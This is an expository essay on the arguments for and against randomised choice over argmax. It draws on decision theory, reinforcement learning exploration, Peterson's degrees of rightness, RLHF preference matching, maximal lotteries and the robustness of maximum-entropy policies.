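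In a well-known version of the problem, a professor driving home has to turn off after the second of two identical barns. When she sees a barn, she can't recall whether she has already passed one. Getting home quickly is worth 3, turning too early is worth 0, and never turning is worth 1. If she doesn't randomize, her best plan is never to turn, which is worth 1. If she turns at each barn with probability 1/4, her expected utility is 9/8.

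Zollman considers this perhaps the best argument for randomising so far, but worries that she won't stick to the plan. When she sees a barn, she puts the chance that it is the second one at 3/7. Turning for certain is then worth 9/7, more than the 9/8 she expected when she set out. But she should compare it with what the plan is worth at that moment, which by the same probabilities is also 9/7, so she gains nothing by turning for certain at this barn.

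Icard also describes a restaurant owner who wants to know how many different people visited in a year but has no room for a list. The owner randomly picks a formula that turns each customer's name into a number between 0 and 1, and remembers only the lowest number so far. Returning customers get the same number, so they don't affect the result. With n different customers, the lowest number is typically around 1/n, so its reciprocal estimates n. No deterministic method with so little memory gets close to n for every possible record of visits.

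This example needs a different explanation from the stop signs, because the owner draws only once, when picking the formula. For any given probabilities over the possible records, some fixed formula does at least as well on average as a random one, by the averaging argument. The owner needs to pick at random only to get a guarantee that holds for every record.

Animals seem to use randomness much as Icard's second reason recommends. In experiments that Armando Machado published in 1993, pigeons pecked a left or a right key and got more food the more evenly they produced all sequences of a given length. For sequences of one peck, they learned to alternate, and for sequences of two, to repeat left, left, right, right. Sequences of three require a repeating pattern of eight pecks, which no pigeon showed. Almost all of them pecked in a way that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from chance.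 They had no preference between the keys to express, and the eight-peck pattern was too long for them to remember.

### Learning by trial and error

Agents also sample to learn. According to *MaxInfoRL* (2024), many reinforcement learning algorithms are built on Boltzmann exploration, which applies softmax to the agent's current estimates of each action's value. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never find out that another is better. Sampling reduces this risk because the agent eventually tries every action.

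Suppose an agent will send ten messages of the same kind. Reply A is always worth 2. Reply B has a 1/4 chance of being worth 4 every time and a 3/4 chance of being worth 0 every time. Sending B once reveals which is true, and until then its expected value is 1 per message.

| Policy | Expected total over ten messages |
|---|---|
| Always send A | 20.0 |
| Softmax at β = 1 on current expected scores | 20.7 |
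| Send each reply with the probability that it is the better one | 22.2 |
| Send B first, then whichever reply is better | 23.5 |

Both sampling policies beat always sending A, because the agent usually learns what B is worth. But it may send several messages before trying B, and under softmax it still sometimes sends the worse reply after learning which one is worse. The best plan is deterministic and starts by trying B once. Argmax also selects this plan if the scores include the value of what the agent will learn, since sending B first is then worth 23.5 and sending A first is worth at most 23.

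Icard notes that a Bayesian agent always has such a plan, but that finding it is intractable in realistic problems. Sampling might then look like the best method the agent has. But *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple alternative called optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward based on how uncertain the estimate is, then takes the action with the highest total. An action the agent has rarely tried gets a large bonus, which shrinks as evidence comes in. This method needs no random draw, but choosing the size of the bonus is difficult.

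Plain softmax treats an average of three trials the same as an average of a thousand. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the usual form of Boltzmann exploration is no better at limiting lost reward than ε-greedy choice, which ignores the scores when it explores.

Choosing each action with the probability that it is best, which statisticians call posterior sampling, comes closer to justifying proportional sampling. It responds to uncertainty, since an action with little evidence behind it keeps a fair chance of being the best. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues report that one version has the same guarantee on lost reward as a refined form of the optimistic method. Posterior sampling is therefore a respectable way to learn, but an agent isn't obliged to use it. The result also doesn't apply to an agent that samples in proportion to utilities, because it requires the grades to be probabilities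 of being best.

*Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) examines problems with a great many actions, many of them nearly as good as the best. In these problems, plain softmax can do almost as well as always taking the action with the highest estimate, even though softmax ignores uncertainty. But the agent then has little need to sample, because always taking the highest estimate already works well.

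The value of exploring also falls as fewer decisions remain. With ten messages to send, trying B loses one point on average at first and gains half a point on each later message. With three left, the agent breaks even. With two or fewer, it should send A, because too few messages remain to make up the loss.

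## Degrees of rightness and the preferences of many people

An agent has reason to randomise when it can't hide its plans from an opponent, can't remember something relevant or needs to explore options it doesn't know well. The philosopher Martin Peterson defends sampling even for an agent that knows every relevant fact and has graded its options without error. He holds that an act can be partly right and partly wrong, and that an agent choosing among such acts should pick one at random, giving a higher probability to acts that are more right.

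### Acts that are partly right

Peterson first developed this view at length in *The Dimensions of Consequentialism* (2013). Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences, and most treat every act as either right or wrong. Peterson argues that several values matter separately, including wellbeing, equality and risk, and that there is no precise way to weigh all of them against each other.

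*Multi-dimensional consequentialism and degrees of rightness* (Andrić and Tanyi, 2015) discusses one of Peterson's examples. An agent can give Alice 100 units of wellbeing and Bob 50, or give them 60 each. The first option produces more total wellbeing (150 against 120), and the second is more equal. Peterson concludes that each option is right to some degree and wrong to some degree. He has since extended the idea beyond consequentialism. *How to make progress in moral theory* (Seidel, 2026) criticises this newer project. According to Seidel, Peterson now combines degrees of rightness with the claim that both consequences and deontological concerns determine what is right.

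The 2013 book also distinguishes an act's degree of rightness from its strength, which is the amount of value at stake. Other things being equal, saving two people has twice the strength of saving one, even if each act is entirely right in its own situation. Under Peterson's weighted-force rule, the agent multiplies the degree to which the act is right by the strength for each value, then adds the products to get the act's moral force. The agent chooses each act with probability proportional to its force.

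Suppose the unequal option is right to degree 1 for wellbeing and 0.5 for equality, and the equal option is right to degree 0.8 for wellbeing and 1 for equality. If wellbeing has a strength of 3 and equality a strength of 2, the unequal option has a force of 4 and the equal option a force of 4.4. The agent then takes the unequal option 48% of the time and the equal one 52%.

This is Luce's rule with moral force as the weight, so it has the same problem with near-duplicates. If the agent can give Alice and Bob 60 each through either of two banks and lists these as separate acts, the chance of choosing the unequal option falls to 31%.

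### Five criteria for choosing

*Rational Choice for Gradualists* (2023), a chapter of Peterson's later book *Ethics in the Gray Area*, compares five criteria for what a conscientious agent may rationally do. Here is how they apply to someone who can either keep a promise, which is right to degree 0.6, or break it to help a stranger, which is right to degree 0.4.

| Criterion | When an act is rationally permissible | In the example |
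|---|---|---|
| Maximising | No option is right to a greater degree | Keep the promise |
| Liberal | The act is not entirely wrong | Do either |
| Threshold | The act is not more wrong than right | Keep the promise |
| Gappy | There is no fact of the matter if the act is partly right and partly wrong | No answer |
| Probabilistic | The agent chooses a partly right act at random, with a probability that reflects its degree of rightness | Keep the promise with probability 60%, help the stranger with probability 40% |

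Peterson considers the probabilistic criterion the most plausible. Unlike the weighted-force rule, it mentions only the degree of rightness and not the strength.

The degrees in this example add up to 1, but they needn't. Peterson elsewhere imagines three ways of distributing wellbeing between Alice and Bob: 99 and 1, 50 and 49, or nothing for either. He suggests that the second might be right to degree 0.99, and the others to roughly 0.5, the first because it has the highest total and the third because it is perfectly equal. If the agent draws in proportion to these degrees, it chooses the second distribution about half the time and each of the others, including the one that leaves both people with nothing, about a quarter of the time.

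A defender could convert the degrees into probabilities more steeply. Squaring them first would reduce the chance of the third distribution from 25% to 17%. But the criterion requires only that the probability "reflects" the degree, and the degrees don't determine how steep the conversion should be. Likewise, the axioms for softmax don't determine β.

The averaging argument also seems to apply here. In the promise example, the draw has an average degree of rightness of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, against 0.6 for keeping the promise. Peterson can accept this figure because he denies that a rational agent should maximise rightness. His case for the draw therefore depends on what other reason the agent has to give the less right act a chance.

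### Deontic leaps

Peterson's main argument for degrees of rightness concerns what he calls deontic leaps. ("Deontic" means concerning what is right or wrong to do.) In the account that Andrić and Tanyi quote, a deontic leap occurs when a verdict on an act fails to reflect every morally relevant aspect of the situation. Calling the unequal distribution simply right is such a leap, because the verdict doesn't reflect the inequality.

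Peterson compares this with football. A team that wins 3–1 gets the same result as one that wins 4–1, and the losing side's goal makes no difference. He argues that in ethics the final verdict should reflect every moral consideration, including those that are outweighed.

Graded verdicts alone do not imply that an agent should choose at random. In a review of the 2013 book, Bader quotes Peterson's further argument that an agent that always chose the act with the highest degree of rightness would ignore that the others were also right to a high degree. Rationality, on Peterson's view, requires the agent to "give the right-making features of each act their due".

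Andrić and Tanyi reject the first step. They argue that a moral theory can count the unequal option as right with respect to wellbeing and wrong with respect to equality, then judge it simply "right" overall, without leaving any value out of the analysis. They also use the football example against the argument. A team wins because it scored more goals, but "won" is a yes-or-no property that does not reveal the score, and nobody thinks this makes it defective. Crisp (2016), in *Rightness, parsimony, and consequentialism*, also defends the ordinary view of rightness against the charge.

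Andrić and Tanyi add that an overall verdict should guide action, and that it fails to do so if no act would be entirely right. An overall verdict also helps to determine blame. If every available act is partly wrong, an agent may be blameworthy whatever it does, which they find implausible.

Peterson's second version of the argument uses Philippa Foot's distinction between evidential and verdictive considerations. That someone is breaking a promise is evidential, because it is evidence about whether the act is wrong, whereas that someone is doing something immoral is verdictive. Peterson maintains that the final analysis must preserve verdictive considerations. Andrić and Tanyi reply that a verdictive consideration in Foot's sense already is the overall verdict, so it can't be something the verdict has to reflect. Peterson needs an intermediate kind of reason, such as "wrong as far as equality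 is concerned", and Andrić and Tanyi doubt that this counts as a reason in addition to the inequality itself.

Even if Peterson is right in this dispute, the question of how to choose remains open. Andrić and Tanyi point out that the weighted-force rule uses the assessments of each value, which come before any overall verdict. Someone who thinks every act is simply right or wrong overall could therefore still use the rule. Someone who accepts degrees of rightness could also follow the maximising criterion and always take the act with the highest degree of rightness.

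### A chance of loss with no chance of gain

Bader's main objection is that randomising between options that can't be ranked may leave the agent worse off and can't leave it better off. Suppose the agent has arranged for Alice to get 101 units of wellbeing and Bob 51. Someone offers to replace this with 60 each and, if the agent accepts, then offers to replace that with 100 for Alice and 50 for Bob. In both choices, one option has a higher total and the other is more equal, so the agent randomises, say, by flipping a fair coin each time.

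The agent then keeps the original arrangement half the time, ends with 60 each a quarter of the time, and ends with 100 and 50 a quarter of the time. The last result is worse than the original for both Alice and Bob, and it is no more equal. None of the possible results is better than the original, so an agent that declined the first offer would avoid the risk and lose nothing.

Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. Peterson anticipated the objection and replied that it would also count against standard expected utility theory. An agent that randomises in infinitely many such choices is certain to lose everything, but so is an agent that follows the standard theory through an infinite series of gambles. Bader answers that the objection doesn't need an infinite series. The two coin flips already show that the randomising agent accepts a chance of loss and gets nothing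 in return, whereas a gambler gets a chance of gain.

The reply is also awkward for Peterson because he uses money pumps against rival theories that let an agent choose freely between options it can't rank. In the example, such an agent might accept both offers and be certain to end up with 100 and 50, whereas choosing by coin flip reduces the chance of that outcome to one in four. Bader thinks this changes only how far someone can exploit the agent.

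Andrić and Tanyi question whether money pumps count against a moral theory, since being irrational is different from being wrong. But Peterson presents the weighted-force rule as a claim about rationality, so he can't use this defence. A better one might be to let the agent remember what it has given up and refuse anything worse. The agent would then reject the second offer and avoid the money pump, but because of the added restriction rather than the draw.

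### Almost equal amounts of one good

Bader also considers an agent that can produce either of two nearly equal amounts of utility. Suppose the amounts are 100 and 99, so that producing 100 is right to degree 1 and producing 99 is right to degree 0.99. If the agent chooses between them with probabilities proportional to these degrees, it produces the smaller amount 49.7% of the time. Bader calls this completely irrational, and it is hard to disagree, because the smaller amount serves no other value better.

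Peterson's theory has an answer to Bader's case, because the probabilistic criterion applies only to acts that are neither entirely right nor entirely wrong. If one act is entirely right, a conscientious agent should do it. The agent in Bader's case should then always produce the 100.

But this exception creates a sharp break. Suppose the act that produces 99 units also leads to very slightly more equality. Neither act is now best in every respect, so neither is entirely right, and both have degrees of rightness close to 1. A difference in equality that might be too small to notice therefore moves the agent from always producing 100 units to choosing the two acts almost equally often. This is a leap in behaviour, although the argument began as an objection to leaps in verdicts.

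Sampling in proportion to rightness causes similar trouble in emergencies. If a rescue is right only to degree 0.99 because it involves some minor wrong, and standing by is right to degree 0.01, an agent that samples lets the person drown one time in a hundred. Under the maximising criterion, the agent always carries out the rescue and can still acknowledge the wrong.

### Whether the degrees are already a single ranking

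Peterson normalises wellbeing, equality and risk to a common scale from 0 to 1, because the agent can't draw in proportion to quantities it can't compare. The scale also has the true zero that a proportional draw requires. Bader objects that normalising the values undermines the reason for drawing. If the agent can say that one option is right to degree 0.6 overall and another to degree 0.4, it has already weighed the values against each other and might as well take the option with the higher degree.

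Peterson replies that his theory combines degrees of rightness, not consequences, so equality and wellbeing may remain incomparable as values even though the obligations they generate can be combined. Bader doubts that we can put the obligations on one scale without being able to do the same with the values behind them, particularly if we are consequentialists, who derive what is right from what is good.

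The method of combining degrees can also give some values too little weight. In one method from the appendix to Peterson's book, an act's overall degree is the highest degree it reaches on any single value. Suppose one act scores 0.90 on wellbeing and 0 on equality and risk, and another scores 0.89 on all three. Their overall degrees are 0.90 and 0.89, so a draw in proportion to these degrees slightly favours the first act, even though it scores 0 on two of the three values. Bader thinks this conflicts with Peterson's own reason for rejecting maximisation. Averaging would avoid this result, but Bader argues that it has problems when different acts involve different values.

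Another way to restore a yes-or-no verdict, due to Bader, is to define a new property, rightness*, that an act has if and only if no alternative is right to a greater degree. Peterson would object that an agent shouldn't maximise rightness, but one can also define rightness* so that it belongs to the random draw itself. Peterson considers this and replies that his rule concerns rationality, not morality. He and a traditional consequentialist could then agree that the agent should draw at random and disagree only about whether that "should" is rational or moral.

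### What one draw can honour

Suppose the agent chooses between the two distributions by lottery and the unequal one comes up. Alice gets 100 and Bob gets 50, just as they would have if the agent had chosen this option outright. Equality affected only the probability of this outcome. Someone who thinks that the football result should reflect the losing side's goal may find it odd to meet this demand by giving the losing side a chance of winning.

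Over many decisions, a random draw makes a visible difference. If the agent faces the same choice on a hundred days and draws each time, it will choose the equal distribution on about half of them. But the agent could get almost the same proportions without chance by alternating between the two options, which would also prevent a long run of decisions against the same value. A random draw is distinctive only when the agent decides once, which is also when its effect on the outcome is hardest to detect.

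The draw may matter more when the options benefit different people. If Bob would benefit from the act not taken, he at least had a chance, which is one reason why people use lotteries for scarce goods. This reason doesn't apply to a choice between equality and total wellbeing, because neither is a person who could be owed a chance. Even when people's lives are at stake, philosophers disagree about when a lottery is appropriate. In *Mixed Feelings About Mixed Solutions*, Gertken criticises Peterson's proposal that an agent should sometimes save the larger group and sometimes hold a lottery, depending on the sizes of the groups.

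An agent also has other ways to respond to the reasons it didn't act on. If it breaks a promise so that it can help a stranger, it can apologise and make amends. It can also look for a compromise that serves both values tolerably well, such as 80 for Alice and 60 for Bob. These responses affect the people concerned, while an outcome that wasn't drawn does not.

### When the grades are shares of a population

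The case for sampling looks stronger when the grades measure how many people prefer each option, because the losing options then have supporters. Suppose that on a question of taste, 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. An assistant that follows argmax always gives everyone A.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) study this problem in language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training them. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to be more likely to produce answers with high rewards. Xiao and colleagues start with an even closer split, with 51% of people preferring one answer and 49% the other. The reward model scores the first answer slightly higher, so a language model that simply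 maximised reward would always give that answer.

In practice, developers also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as in the formula for weighting a reference policy. This penalty doesn't restore the 60:40 division. At β = 1, the trained model's odds of choosing A over B are its original odds multiplied by the population's odds, which are 1.5 to 1. A model that originally chose A 90% of the time ends up choosing it 93% of the time. One that originally chose A 20% of the time ends up choosing it 27% of the time, so it still usually gives the minority's answer.

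If the original model almost never gives the minority's answer, that answer can nearly disappear after training. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse and prove that it can happen even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. When they drew pairs of answers from the language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the original models often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments, so it tends to fall steeply as the text gets longer.

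### Preference matching

To correct this, Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, in which the model gives answers in the proportions implied by the reward model. The reward model fitted to a 60:40 split scores A higher than B by 0.405, the logarithm of 1.5. Softmax at β = 1 turns this gap back into probabilities of 60% and 40%. Unlike in the general case, β is fixed here, because the scores were derived from population shares using a softmax formula, and recovering those shares requires the same β.

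Xiao and colleagues prove that the entropy bonus from the earlier derivation of softmax is the only bonus of its kind that produces this match, apart from terms that don't affect the solution. They require matching only for questions with no single correct answer, since there is no reason for the model to get a sum wrong 40% of the time just because 40% of people do.

The simplest version of the method worked badly on real text. For OPT-1.3B, it raised perplexity (lower is generally better) from about 7 to more than 2,300. This is probably because most possible strings are meaningless, and softmax can give a large total probability to bad options when there are very many of them. Xiao and colleagues therefore used the entropy bonus only for answers to which the original model assigned a high enough probability, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

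With this change, Llama-2-7B came closer to the reward model's proportions. The average divergence between their preferences over pairs of answers fell from 2.23 under standard training to 1.57. For OPT-1.3B it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. The change also had drawbacks for Llama-2-7B in the same setting. Perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and the average answer more than doubled in length. Despite the closer match, its answers became less varied as measured by entropy, which fell from 1.05 to 0.79. These results measure closeness to the reward model, which may itself misrepresent what people prefer.

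Preference matching can misrepresent a population when there are more than two answers. Suppose the 40% who prefer B are equally happy with any of ten paraphrases of it, and the other 60% prefer A to all ten. A still wins each comparison with a paraphrase by 60 to 40. But softmax gives A a weight of 1.5 and each paraphrase a weight of 1, so the model gives A only 13% of the time. Picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite answer would keep A at 60%, but pairwise comparisons don't always reveal people's favourites.

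Even a perfect match satisfies fewer people than argmax if the assistant can't tell its users apart. With the 60:40 division, argmax gives 60% of users the answer they prefer, compared with 52% for a proportional draw. But the proportional draw gives someone in the minority a 40% chance of getting their preferred answer, instead of none. Whether this is worth the loss depends on how much we value that chance and how strongly people hold their preferences. If the 40% care twice as much as the 60%, an assistant that maximises total satisfaction should always give B.

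Xiao and colleagues use the example of a restaurant chain deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain would care whether its customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. But an assistant that recommended the vegan dish in 90% of conversations would give the chain little help in any one of them. The assistant would do better to state the split, and argmax can select that answer if the reward model scores it highest.

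### Maximal lotteries

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing standard RLHF with maximal lotteries, another random rule for populations. This rule doesn't make probabilities proportional to support. It uses the margin of one answer over another, which is the number of people who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. Suppose two players each pick an answer, and each player's payoff is the margin of their answer over the other's. A maximal lottery is a way of picking at random that has an expected payoff of at least zero, whatever the opponent does.

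If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the maximal lottery selects it with probability 1. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, it always selects A, as argmax does. Adding ten paraphrases of B doesn't change this, because A still beats each of them.

The maximal lottery spreads its probability when majorities form a cycle. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Ana ranks red above blue above green, Bob ranks green above red above blue, and Carla ranks blue above green above red. Red beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each by two votes to one, so it gives each colour a probability of one third.

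When the cycle is uneven, the probabilities can differ greatly from the shares of support. Suppose 45 people rank red above blue above green, 25 rank blue above green above red, and 30 rank green above red above blue.

| Colour | First choices | Probability in the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 45% | 40% |
| Blue | 25% | 10% |
| Green | 30% | 50% |

Red beats blue by 50 votes, blue beats green by 40, and green beats red by 10. In a three-way cycle like this, each colour's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Green is therefore the most likely to be chosen, although fewer than a third of the people put it first. As in the simplified poker game, the right probabilities depend on how the options compare with each other, so an agent can't work them out from the support for each option.

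The method also guards against a fault in the scores. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard RLHF in effect ranks answers by the Borda rule. Under this rule, an answer earns one point each time a person ranks it above another answer. Suppose two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though three of the five people put blue first. If green were not an option, blue would win by 3 points to 2.

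An agent that followed argmax on these scores would always choose red. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so preference matching with the same reward model would also choose red most often. The maximal lottery always chooses blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, an existing family of training methods, approximates maximal lotteries. They also report that in controlled experiments the method followed majority preferences more reliably than standard RLHF.

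However, a maximal lottery does not help a permanent minority. If the same 40% lose to the same 60% on every question, they never get their way, because the lottery always picks the majority winner when there is one. Someone who favours sampling because minorities deserve a turn needs a proportional rule or a fixed rotation, and has to accept that the assistant will often give the answer that most people like less.

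## Sampling as a hedge against the worst-case reward

Another argument for sampling is that the scores may be wrong. An agent that always takes its highest-scoring action relies on that one score being right. If it spreads its choice over several actions, it may do tolerably well even when the true reward differs from the one in its model. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether the agent judges a policy by its average reward or by its worst-case value, the lowest average reward the policy could receive across a stated set of possible reward functions.

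### Two actions and an unknown reward

Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it always takes the first action, its worst-case value is 0, because the second may be the good one. If it chooses between them with equal probability, it takes the good action half the time whichever one that is, so its worst-case value is 0.5. No policy has a higher worst-case value, because any policy that favours one action averages less than 0.5 if the other is the good one.

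Now suppose the agent thinks the first action is the good one with probability 0.6.

| Policy | Average reward | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the first action | 0.60 | 0 |
| Draw 60:40, matching the beliefs | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Draw evenly | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Argmax has the higher average reward, as follows from the averaging argument, but sampling has the higher worst-case reward. Sampling is the better choice only if the agent cares about the worst case for its own sake, perhaps because it has little confidence in the figure of 0.6.

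It's hard to find a standard that favours the 60:40 draw, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. Suppose the agent gives the worst-case value a weight of w and the average reward a weight of 1 − w. If w is below 1/6, it should always take the first action, and if w is above 1/6, it should draw evenly. At exactly 1/6, both policies and every draw between them are equally good. The 60:40 draw is never the only best policy, so this example supports an even draw but not a graded one. Justifying graded sampling would require a different set of possible reward functions.

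### The set of errors that softmax guards against

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, describe such a set. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise its reward plus its entropy, which for a single decision gives softmax. They prove that this sum equals the policy's worst-case value over that set of reward functions. In the proof, an adversary who knows the policy picks the reward function from the set that is worst for the policy.

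The result is easiest to follow for one decision, with entropy measured against a uniform policy. This means subtracting log n from the entropy, so that an even draw over n actions gets zero and every other policy gets less. Let d(a) be the true reward of action a minus its score. The set contains every combination of changes for which

mean of exp(−β × d(a)) ≤ 1,

where the mean gives all n actions equal weight. If the scores are exactly right, every d(a) is 0 and the mean is exactly 1. Lowering one action's reward pushes the mean above 1, so the adversary has to raise another action's reward to compensate.

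1. Under policy P, the average reward is the average score plus Σ P(a) × d(a). The adversary tries to make this last sum as low as possible.
2. Let q(a) = exp(−β × d(a))/n. The condition now says that the numbers q(a) add up to at most 1, and each change is d(a) = −log(n × q(a))/β.
3. Substituting this into the sum gives (−Σ P(a) × log q(a) − log n)/β. By a standard inequality, −Σ P(a) × log q(a) is lowest when q is the same as P, and it then equals the policy's entropy, H.
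4. The worst-case value is therefore the average score + (H − log n)/β. The last term is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest worst-case value is the one that maximises average score + H/β, which is softmax.

For the three replies at β = 1, softmax has an average score of 1.58 and an entropy of 0.83. Their sum minus log 3, or 1.10, gives a guarantee of about 1.31. Argmax has an average score of 2 and zero entropy, so its guarantee is about 0.90. Softmax scores 0.425 lower on average than argmax if the scores are right, but its worst-case value is 0.41 higher.

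The table shows how the two policies do under six reward functions. The softmax probabilities always come from the original scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| True rewards of A, B, C | Mean of exp(−d) | In the set? | Softmax average | Argmax reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (scores are right) | 1.00 | Yes | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 1.31, 1.31, 1.31 | 1.00 | Yes | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 1, 2.96, 1.96 | 1.00 | Yes | 1.57 | 1.00 |
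| 1, 1, 0 (only A is overrated) | 1.57 | No | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2, 0 (A and B are swapped) | 1.36 | No | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 1, 0, −1 (all are overrated) | 2.72 | No | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The second row is the worst case for softmax. All three replies are worth 1.31, so every policy gets 1.31 and none can guarantee more. But an agent that expected these rewards would have no reason to sample, because sending A would do just as well. Softmax has the better guarantee only because the adversary would choose different rewards against argmax, lowering A almost to 0.90 and raising B and C enormously.

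In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) point out that the guarantee is useful even if the agent never meets an adversary, because it limits how badly the agent can do. This limit holds as long as the real reward function belongs to the set.

### Reasons to expect those errors

The set leaves out some ordinary errors. If any reward changes, its condition requires the changes to average above zero across the menu, so the actions must be better on average than their scores suggest. This excludes a model that overrates the action it scores highest and gets everything else right, as well as one that only swaps the scores of two replies.

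A defender of softmax can widen the set by replacing the limit of 1 with a larger number, K. This lowers every policy's worst-case value by log(K)/β, so softmax with the same β is still the best policy. If K is just large enough to admit the swap of A and B, softmax guarantees 1.00 and argmax 0.59. Leaving out a particular error therefore does not defeat the argument. The shape of the set, meaning which errors can occur together, matters more.

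Suppose instead that each score may be too high or too low by up to 1, independently of the others. In the worst case, all of them are too high by 1, so argmax gets 1.00 and softmax gets 0.58. An agent that wants the best guarantee should therefore always send A. If some scores are less certain than others, it should take the action whose score has the highest lower limit. For example, if A might be overrated by 1.5 but B by only 0.2, their lower limits are 0.5 and 0.8, so the agent should always send B. Uncertainty about the scores alone therefore doesn't justify sampling, even for an agent that cares only about the worst case. Sampling helps when different actions do badly under different reward functions, as in the two-action example.

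In a 2021 paper, Eysenbach and Levine tested policies on problems where different actions do badly under different reward functions. They generated ten problems, each with five actions and five random reward functions, and measured each policy's worst-case value as a share of the best achievable. Taking the action with the highest lower limit reached 56%, and choosing uniformly at random reached 60%. Their own method, which calculated scores from the reward functions and then applied softmax to them, reached 91%.

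Eysenbach and Levine also prove that for any set of reward functions, there are scores for which softmax gives the best worst-case policy. The scores in the proof are the logarithms of that policy's probabilities, so the agent would need to know the policy before it could calculate them. Neither result shows that an agent should apply softmax to the scores it gets from its reward model.

The size of the set also depends on the menu. With three replies at β = 1, A's reward can fall by at most 1.10. If A competes with a thousand replies that score 0, its reward can fall by almost 6.9. It can fall by 5 if each of the thousand bad replies turns out to be only 0.16 better than its score. A designer who uses the same β on both menus is in effect guarding against a much larger error in A's score on the longer one, although adding bad replies doesn't change how good A is.

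Even the claim that more randomness protects against more errors depends on how one measures entropy. If entropy is measured relative to a uniform policy, lowering β enlarges the set of reward functions the policy guards against. With ordinary entropy, which is never negative, the set contains only reward functions in which every action is worth at least its score. Eysenbach and Levine report the "somewhat surprising" result that a higher temperature makes this set smaller. The softmax policy is the same under both conventions, so anyone who says it is robust to a certain range of errors has to state which convention they are using.

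A designer may have better grounds for the hedge when training penalises departures from a reference policy. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) characterises the set of reward changes for penalties of this kind. With the KL penalty, the calculation above still works if the mean in the condition weights each action by its reference probability. In the earlier example, the original model sent A, B and C with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, so at β = 1 A's reward could fall by up to 3.0 and C's by only 0.22. It is reasonable to assume larger possible errors for rare replies if the reward model learned mostly from replies like the ones the original model often gives, since it then has the least evidence about the rare ones.

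Brekelmans and colleagues also cover other penalties, including the Tsallis entropies, which lead to different sets of reward errors and different policies. So a designer who wants robustness has to decide which errors to guard against before concluding that softmax is the right rule.

Experiments show that spreading choices can help with errors that nobody derived from the theorem. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The policy trained without an entropy bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The policy trained with the bonus used many routes, some of which still reached the goal. In another task, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole. When they moved the hole by 1.5 or 2 centimetres in the worst direction, only the policy trained with the bonus still succeeded. Both policies succeeded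 with smaller shifts and failed with larger ones.

Graded randomness also did better than indiscriminate noise. In a navigation task, adding noise to a deterministic policy could get the agent round a new obstacle, but also led it into areas with a heavy penalty. The policy trained with an entropy bonus acted almost deterministically near those areas and varied its route elsewhere.

These tests mostly changed the environment and kept the reward the same. Eysenbach and Levine did test altered rewards on four control tasks, but they drew the worst-case reward from the set the theorem covers. The policy's success on those tasks confirms the mathematics without showing that real reward models err in this way.

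*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) comes closer to the practical problem, with experiments in which agents trained on a deliberately altered reward and were then tested on the true one. On two simulated tasks, agents did better with some entropy than with none, but too much made performance worse. A designer who doesn't know how the reward is wrong will struggle to choose the right amount.

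### Before and after the draw

The guarantee of 1.31 is an average over the possible draws, but the agent sends only one reply. Over the same set of reward functions, the lowest possible reward is about 0.90 for A, −0.10 for B and −1.10 for C. Once the agent draws a reply, it is guaranteed only the lowest reward for that reply.

In the two-action example, the even draw guarantees an expected reward of 0.5, but the agent always receives either 0 or 1. With 60:40 beliefs, an agent that always takes the first action has a 40% chance of getting 0. The even draw raises this to 50%, so by the agent's own beliefs the hedge makes the bad result more likely. An investor who splits money between two shares owns some of each, while an agent that draws between two actions takes only one. A third action worth 0.5 for certain would match the even draw's guarantee, and the agent would actually receive 0.5.

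Decision theorists have argued about hedging by coin flip since 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. The first holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and the second holds 50 of each. Each question offers a choice between two bets, such as red from the first urn or red from the second. A bet wins a prize if a ball drawn at random from its urn is the right colour. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the second urn. Economists call this dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion.

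Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that tossing a coin removes the problem. A person who is free to pick the colour can toss a fair coin and bet on red from the first urn if it lands heads, or black if tails. Whichever colour comes out of the urn, the coin had a 50% chance of picking it, so the first urn is as good as the second. The coin toss is the two-action hedge with the colours as the actions.

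Saito (2015), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, asks when someone would accept that a random choice eliminates the effects of uncertainty. Raiffa assesses the coin toss by considering each colour of ball in turn, and finds a 50% chance of winning every time. One can also consider each side of the coin in turn. After heads, the person holds a bet on red from an urn with unknown contents, and after tails, a bet on black from the same urn, so either way they face the uncertainty they wanted to avoid. Saito regards both views as legitimate and thinks the second is more natural if the colour of the ball has not yet been determined when the coin lands.

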